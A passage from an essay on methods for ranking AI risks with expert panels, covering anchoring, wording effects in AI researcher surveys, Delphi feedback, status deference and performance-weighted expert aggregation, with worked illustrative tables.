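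A risk's name can also influence judges, apart from the risk's attributes. According to EPA's *2000 Progress Report* (2000), the Carnegie Mellon team planned an experiment in which some participants would see only tables of numbers for "Risk A" and "Risk B", while others would also see descriptions of the risks. AI panels could run a similar test. If judges rank an anonymous risk low and then raise it on learning that it involves AI, they are responding to something that the table omits. This could be dread or a justified suspicion that the figures are too low, so the organiser would have to ask them.

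Even good questions may not produce weights precise enough to settle a ranking. Large numbers are hard to imagine, and both the underwriters and the students in Wright and colleagues' study underestimated large ratios. An organiser might therefore use a smaller step and ask how many losses of $1 million are as bad as one loss of $10 million. The table shows how the four risks from the first section would rank under each answer, if the judge used the same exponent for losses of every size.

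| Losses of $1 million equal to one of $10 million | Severity exponent | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8.7 | Below 0.940 | Fraud, medical advice, grid attack, pandemic |
| 8.7–9.4 | 0.940–0.974 | Fraud, grid attack, medical advice, pandemic |
| 9.4–10.4 | 0.974–1.015 | Fraud, grid attack, pandemic, medical advice |
| 10.4–10.7 | 1.015–1.028 | Grid attack, fraud, pandemic, medical advice |
| 10.7–11.8 | 1.028–1.074 | Grid attack, pandemic, fraud, medical advice |
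| 11.8–20 | 1.074–1.306 | Pandemic, grid attack, fraud, medical advice |
| Over 20 | Above 1.306 | Pandemic, grid attack, medical advice, fraud |

Answers of 10, 11 and 12 each put a different risk first. Hardly anyone could say confidently which of those numbers matches their values, and the same person might well give a different one next week.

It is therefore better to publish the whole table than to pick one row. Readers can find their own weights in it and see which conclusions hold across many weights. For example, the grid attack ranks first or second for every exponent above 0.94, so an official who can fund two projects has a good case for including it without settling which weights are right. The Carnegie Mellon team took a similar view of its own exercises, arguing that decision makers need a "thick description" of a ranking, including where participants agreed, where they disagreed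 and which risks are likely to cause trouble.

Keeping the weights separate from beliefs also makes a ranking easier to update. The 2012 participants ranked cyberattacks last using sheets written long before AI could find and exploit software flaws. An organiser who had recorded how those participants weighed deaths against economic damage could replace the figures on the cyberattack sheet and recalculate the ranking without repeating the workshops.

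## Anchoring and authority in expert panels

Separate records of beliefs and weights are only as reliable as the judges' answers, which can depend on what a judge saw just before answering or on who had already spoken. Anchoring occurs when a number or example seen beforehand pulls a judge's estimate toward it. The authority effect occurs when panel members shift their answers toward those of a person of high standing, regardless of how accurate that person is.

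### From 2% to one in 30 million

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same threats. They answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then surveyed the same group again, using a form that listed about ten events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before asking people to fill in the X in "1 in X".

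| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

This difference would move AI from the top of almost any ranking by expected loss to near the bottom. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a one in 30 million chance means about 270.

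The ratio between the two rows changed much less. AI's median was 40% of the median for all causes on the first form and 50% on the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other threats to humanity, but hardly any idea what number to give the risk itself. A change of format that would distort a ranking of extinction against fraud might therefore have little effect on a panel that ranks only extinction risks.

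The institute changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. A follow-up suggests that the examples had a large effect. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the podcast episode *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the researchers later removed the lowest odds from the list. Several people then chose the lowest odds that were left. Karger says these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have meant that the risk is very low.

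The second reading also casts doubt on the percentages. Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" on a percentage scale may write 1% or 2% because smaller numbers look odd. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, took the optimistic side on whether AI would wipe out humanity and put the chance at about 15%.

People make errors with very small numbers even when they aren't predicting anything. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson ran five experiments in which people converted proportions below 1% between relative frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. The participants made systematic errors in perceiving the quantities, responding and converting the numbers. An organiser therefore can't assume that "0.001%" and "1 in 100,000" mean the same thing to a judge.

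Asking about an unlikely event may also inflate its estimated probability. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans after the tournament, notes that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. If so, including any risk on a questionnaire raises its estimated probability, and the rarest risks gain most in proportion.

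All of these results come from the public or from general research on numbers. When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the list of examples on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities, and many experts had settled views before the tournament, so the effect should be smaller, but it could still matter. If the same change of form cut the experts' 3% for AI-caused extinction by a factor of only 100, their answer would be 0.03%, well below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

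### How wording changed AI researchers' answers

The best evidence on experts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The team randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so any consistent difference between the answers comes from the wording.

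| What would cause the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second question describes one way the first could come true, so its probability can't be higher. Yet researchers' mean estimate for it was higher, and their median estimate was twice as high. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the means less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey found the same pattern. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

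The doubled median overstates how much the answers differed. Researchers like round numbers, so many of them answer exactly 5% or 10%. The share who gave 10% or more rose by four percentage points, from slightly under half on the first question to slightly over half on the second, and that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. When a panel ranks risks by median probability, small changes in opinion can produce large jumps.

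All respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category got a median of 5%, but its mean was only 9%, compared with 14–19% on the direct questions. The category covers at least as much as extinction, although this question also assumed that human-level AI would arrive. The mean was probably lower partly because respondents who have to share out 100% can't give the worst outcome a high number without lowering the others.

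Wording had a much bigger effect on dates. Half of the researchers gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other half gave the chance of such AI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The survey's widely quoted date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight. The first format alone would have given about 2040, and the second about 2057.

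This matters for risk panels because they usually fix the period, as the MIT study did at five years. If judges thought a harm had an even chance of happening within 17 years, at a constant rate, its chance over five years would be 18%. If the other format led them to say 34 years, the five-year chance would be just under 10%. Nobody knows which format is more accurate.

A third comparison gave the widest gap. The researchers' date for an even chance was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't, but note that people who got the occupations question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job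 that is hard to automate may have led them to give a later final date. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so the gap can't be put down to question order alone.

Grace and colleagues conclude from their own data that if unimportant changes in wording produce large changes in answers, even the average answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

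### Anchors that a panel makes for itself

Even when an organiser avoids misleading examples, the number of levels on the scale anchors the judges. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend to start from an equal share for each category on the form and then adjust too little. On a five-level scale like the MIT study's, an equal share is 20%. An expert who believes the chance of catastrophe, the top level, is 2% but adjusts only halfway from 20% will report 11%. If the organisers had split the top level in two, the same expert would start from 33% for the two together and report about 18%.

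The MIT panel's averages for catastrophe differed between risks, so the experts were clearly doing more than spreading points evenly. But the bias raises low probabilities, the lowest most of all, which makes rare disasters look more alike than the judges think they are. Saeri and colleagues rightly describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated real-world frequencies.

A published threshold can also anchor judges. If they know that the report will highlight every risk above 10%, some will consider whether a risk belongs above or below that threshold instead of estimating how likely it is.

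From the second round on, judges on a Delphi panel also see numbers from the panel itself. A chart of the group's answers shows them where the middle is and pulls them toward it, while a form filled in with their earlier answers pulls them toward no change. A summary of comments determines which arguments everyone sees. Responding to these materials is the purpose of the second round, so an organiser can't simply remove them. However, a judge who moves toward the middle after learning something looks the same as one who moves to avoid being the odd one out.

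The difference can decide a ranking. In the second section, five judges' estimates for the pandemic ran from one in a hundred to one in a million, with a median of one in ten thousand. Suppose each judge sees that median and moves halfway toward it on a logarithmic scale, without any new evidence.

| Method of pooling | Expected annual loss before | Rank | Expected annual loss after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
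| Arithmetic mean | $2.0 billion | 1 | $248 million | 3 |
| Median | $100 million | 4 | $100 million | 4 |
| Geometric mean | $63 million | 4 | $79 million | 4 |

The pandemic drops from first place to third by the arithmetic mean. The spread halves on the logarithmic scale, so the panel also seems more certain than before. The median does not change, which is a good reason to report it next to the mean whenever judges have seen one another's answers.

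### Moves toward the majority and moves toward the truth

Researchers can test whether feedback makes panelists more accurate or just draws them toward the majority by asking questions whose answers can be checked. In *Judgment Change during Delphi-like Procedures*, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) had people make probability forecasts over several rounds. Some saw a statistical summary of the others' answers, some saw written reasons, and some simply answered again. Accuracy improved with either kind of feedback but not with repetition alone. However, with both kinds of feedback, the majority pulled the minority toward its view even when the majority was wrong. People's confidence and expertise were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether they changed their minds.

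The last finding undermines a common defence of Delphi, that the members who know least will change their answers most, moving the group toward those who know more. If knowledge doesn't make people less likely to change their answers, the group moves toward whichever view had more supporters at the start. This is usually an improvement on questions most people get roughly right, but it is dangerous when one expert knows about a weakness that the others have never heard of.

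Reasons still seem to be the better kind of feedback. In an earlier experiment, published in 1996, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics or nothing, but when they did, the new forecast tended to be more accurate. Judging a Delphi by how much its members converge would therefore wrongly favour statistics.

This evidence applies less clearly to AI risk. The experiments used questions whose answers were already known or soon would be, so people could have been partly right from the start. For engineered pandemics, nobody can say whether the majority begins closer to the truth.

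### Status and accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman et al., 2011) tested the usual reason for deferring to senior colleagues, which is that they are more likely to be right. Experts predicted how well they and each of their peers would do on sets of questions, then everyone answered the questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their shared ranking was a poor guide to the actual scores. The researchers recommend using broadly defined groups of experts, structured questions and feedback rather than relying on the most respected people.

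The problem is worse when judges agree about who is most eminent. If each deferred to a different colleague, their errors would partly cancel, but if they all defer to the same person, the errors go in the same direction. The median protects a panel against a single wild estimate, but not once most of the judges have adopted it. Suppose the most worried of the five judges is also the most eminent, and two others adopt that judge's estimate of one in a hundred. Three of the five now give that estimate, so the median rises a hundredfold and the pandemic's expected annual loss goes from $100 million to $10 billion.

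This result doesn't show that experience is worthless, because the study compared experts only with each other, not with untrained people. Status may also matter less among AI researchers than one would fear. In the published version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents' seniority had little effect on how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was.

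Delphi panels hide who holds each view to prevent deference, but members still see the views themselves. In a small field, a favourite argument or turn of phrase may be enough to identify the person behind it. Members can also cite outside authorities. Karger described an exchange in the 2022 tournament in which an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. The two made no progress. If the superforecaster had admired Ord, the expert would have won the point without giving a reason.

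Anonymity also doesn't affect who gets invited. An organiser who recruits through recommendations will tend to get people who respect the same colleagues and have read the same papers, and no later procedure can supply the missing opinions. The gap between SaferAI's two discussion groups illustrates how much it can matter who is invited.

In the MIT paper, Saeri and colleagues list many of their panelists as co-authors and mention that some may work for organisations with a commercial interest in AI, but readers cannot match names to answers. As they argue, reporting only combined results limits the influence of any one person's interests, but it also prevents readers from checking whether employees of AI companies rated their own industry's risks lower. Publishing averages by type of employer would let readers check this without exposing anyone, provided that each group is large enough.

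### Weighting experts by their test results

If reputation is a poor guide to accuracy, an organiser can measure accuracy instead. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method. Experts first answer "seed questions", whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

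Those values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in 20 questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the real expert did. The table applies the standard formula to three invented experts.

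| Expert | Truth below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Expert C's ranges were too narrow, so half of the answers fell outside them. The analyst weights each expert by the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. This rewards precision only when it is justified. To match A's weight, B would need an information score about 1.6 times A's, and C would need one about 7,000 times A's. In practice, C gets a weight of zero, because the analyst usually drops everyone below a minimum calibration score.

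*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies that used the method. Unsurprisingly, weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 32 of them when judged on the same questions that set the weights. In a harder test, which used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the panels, weighted panels won in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. A result that good would be very unlikely if the weights made no difference.

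On the questions held back, however, the weighted panels were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. They scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower. An engineer choosing the thickness of a pipe may gladly accept that trade, but an official worried about rare catastrophes mainly wants ranges that contain the true value. Most of the weight can also fall on one or two people, which removes most of the protection a panel offers. Cooke has a stake in the method, though he and Colson report the unfavourable figures plainly.

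Finding suitable seed questions is the main obstacle for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts can't have a track record on the arrival of human-level AI, however well they know the technology. Questions about next year's cybercrime losses or recorded ransom payments would be a reasonable test for a panel on AI-assisted theft, but a much weaker one for a panel on loss of control.

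Near-term questions may not separate people who disagree about long-run risk. Karger said that tournament participants with very different views of long-run risk had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. A curve that is about to rise steeply and one that will stay flat look much the same at the start. Consistent with this, the Forecasting Research Institute later found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate by mid-2025. Weighting judges by performance would therefore have barely changed the balance between the two groups.

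Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check. If one expert gives each of 20 disasters a one in 1,000 chance and another gives each a one in 100,000 chance, probably none will happen, whichever expert is right. Even if the first expert is right, it would take about 3,000 such events for a 95% chance that at least one happens. Karger suggests asking instead about rare causes of death with known frequencies, such as lightning, bee stings or falling fridges. The answers would show who can handle small numbers, a skill that the respondents who answered 2% or one in 30 million evidently lacked, but they wouldn't show who understands AI.

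It seems justified to use test questions to find the judges whose ranges are far too narrow and show them their results before the real questions begin. But test scores are not a good enough reason to give the best scorer most of the weight on an unprecedented risk, because the test questions are about other things.

### Should anyone ask AI researchers for predictions?

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They say that asking for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and divided researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risk. They also note that the group behind the surveys focuses on existential risk.

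O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey in the summer of 2024 and used 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers concerned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3% named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues present as a correction to the attention such risks receive.

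The newer survey's 3% corrects the AI Impacts median of 5% less than it appears to, because the two surveys measured different things. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry most about misinformation, which is already here, so both figures could come from the same people.

The percentages also depend on how the team sorted the 3,718 written replies into about 50 categories. "Alignment and control", at 4.0%, is separate from existential risk. Combining the two would give as much as 7%, level with jobs. Combining "malicious use" and "misuse" would give as much as 20.5%. Those two are hard to tell apart. Misuse is supposed to mean incorrect or inappropriate use, but the paper's example is a reply about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". As with the invented list that had one or two entries for medical advice, the order depends partly on how finely someone divided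 the subject.

The critics have a stronger case about prediction. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and events since the survey support the critics. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's AI agents solved one in September 2026, less than three years later.

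The survey's published results show plenty of diversity in researchers' views, so the charge that it hid this diversity is only partly fair. 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and nearly half of those who expected more good than bad still saw at least a 5% chance of the worst. But newspapers and policy papers mostly repeat the median. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods, and acknowledges that its own brief description of the 2022 survey may have contributed.

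Neither survey's respondents may represent the whole field. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and O'Donovan and colleagues reported a response rate of 7.6%. AI Impacts checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes bias by age or country less likely, but it doesn't rule out that people worried about AI were more likely to answer.

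The two surveys agree fairly well where they overlap. AI Impacts asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, and false information came first, with 86% of respondents calling for substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues offered a list of possible harms, and disinformation was among the top three for both researchers and the British public. Because the two teams had opposite outlooks and asked different questions, this shared result deserves more trust than either team's headline finding.

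It makes sense to ask AI researchers because somebody has to guess, and they know the technology better than most. The average of many noisy guesses can also be fairly accurate when the errors point in different directions. But it makes sense to ask researchers only about what they know. An AI researcher can judge whether a model will soon be able to find software flaws, but has no special insight into how many criminal groups exist or how a hospital copes without its computers. A panel that estimates these factors separately can give each question to people who know the subject, which isn't possible with a single question about catastrophe.

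### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Private first estimates have the best support. They prevent the first speaker from anchoring everyone else and provide a baseline for measuring later changes. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts privately gave a median of 6% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger doubts that the groups converged much and thinks news during the tournament may have caused some of the change.

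Saeri and colleagues write that revising over several rounds helps to distinguish "stable consensus from premature convergence". Readers can tell which of the two a panel has reached only if the organiser publishes the answers from the first round as well as the last.

Randomizing the order of the risks for each judge is easy, but there is less direct evidence for it. The gap between tasks and occupations suggests that earlier questions can shift later answers, but AI Impacts didn't vary the order separately, so the size of the effect is unknown. Random order would stop the same risk from always being rated higher or lower because of its place on the form, though it wouldn't remove the effect from any one judge's answers.

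Testing for such effects takes more people than most panels have. In the MIT study, at most about 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, and their answers varied by roughly 26 percentage points. If half of them had received a different wording, only a difference of about nine points or more would have been distinguishable from chance. AI Impacts could detect a three-point difference because it had hundreds of answers to each version. Smaller panels will usually have to test their wording on a larger group first.

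The institute's experiments support showing judges several reference values but give little reason to prefer any particular set. Odds ranging from a coin toss to a newborn becoming president give judges a sense of scale, but they also draw answers toward the lowest value. To test for this, an organiser could give half of the judges a list that ends at one in 100,000 and the other half a list that ends at one in 100 million. If the two halves give similar answers, the numbers probably reflect beliefs. If each half settles near the bottom of its own list, the panel has shown only that it considers the risk very unlikely. Karger mentioned a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on which formats produce the most accurate small probabilities. Some formats were doing better, but Karger wasn't sure that the result would hold because the experiment had only a few hundred participants so far.

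Reporting the spread of judges' estimates stops readers from mistaking the median for a consensus, though it doesn't make any judge more accurate. In 2025, the LEAP experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. But according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

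*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, found some forecasts of exactly zero in each of its four risk categories, mostly from superforecasters. The analyst left them out of the averages, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely sure that humanity will survive and that these forecasters probably meant "astronomically low". That is probably right, but dropping the zeros excludes the least worried forecasters and so raises the averages. An organiser can avoid having to decide whether to drop zeros by offering an answer such as "less than one in a billion" and reporting how many judges picked it.
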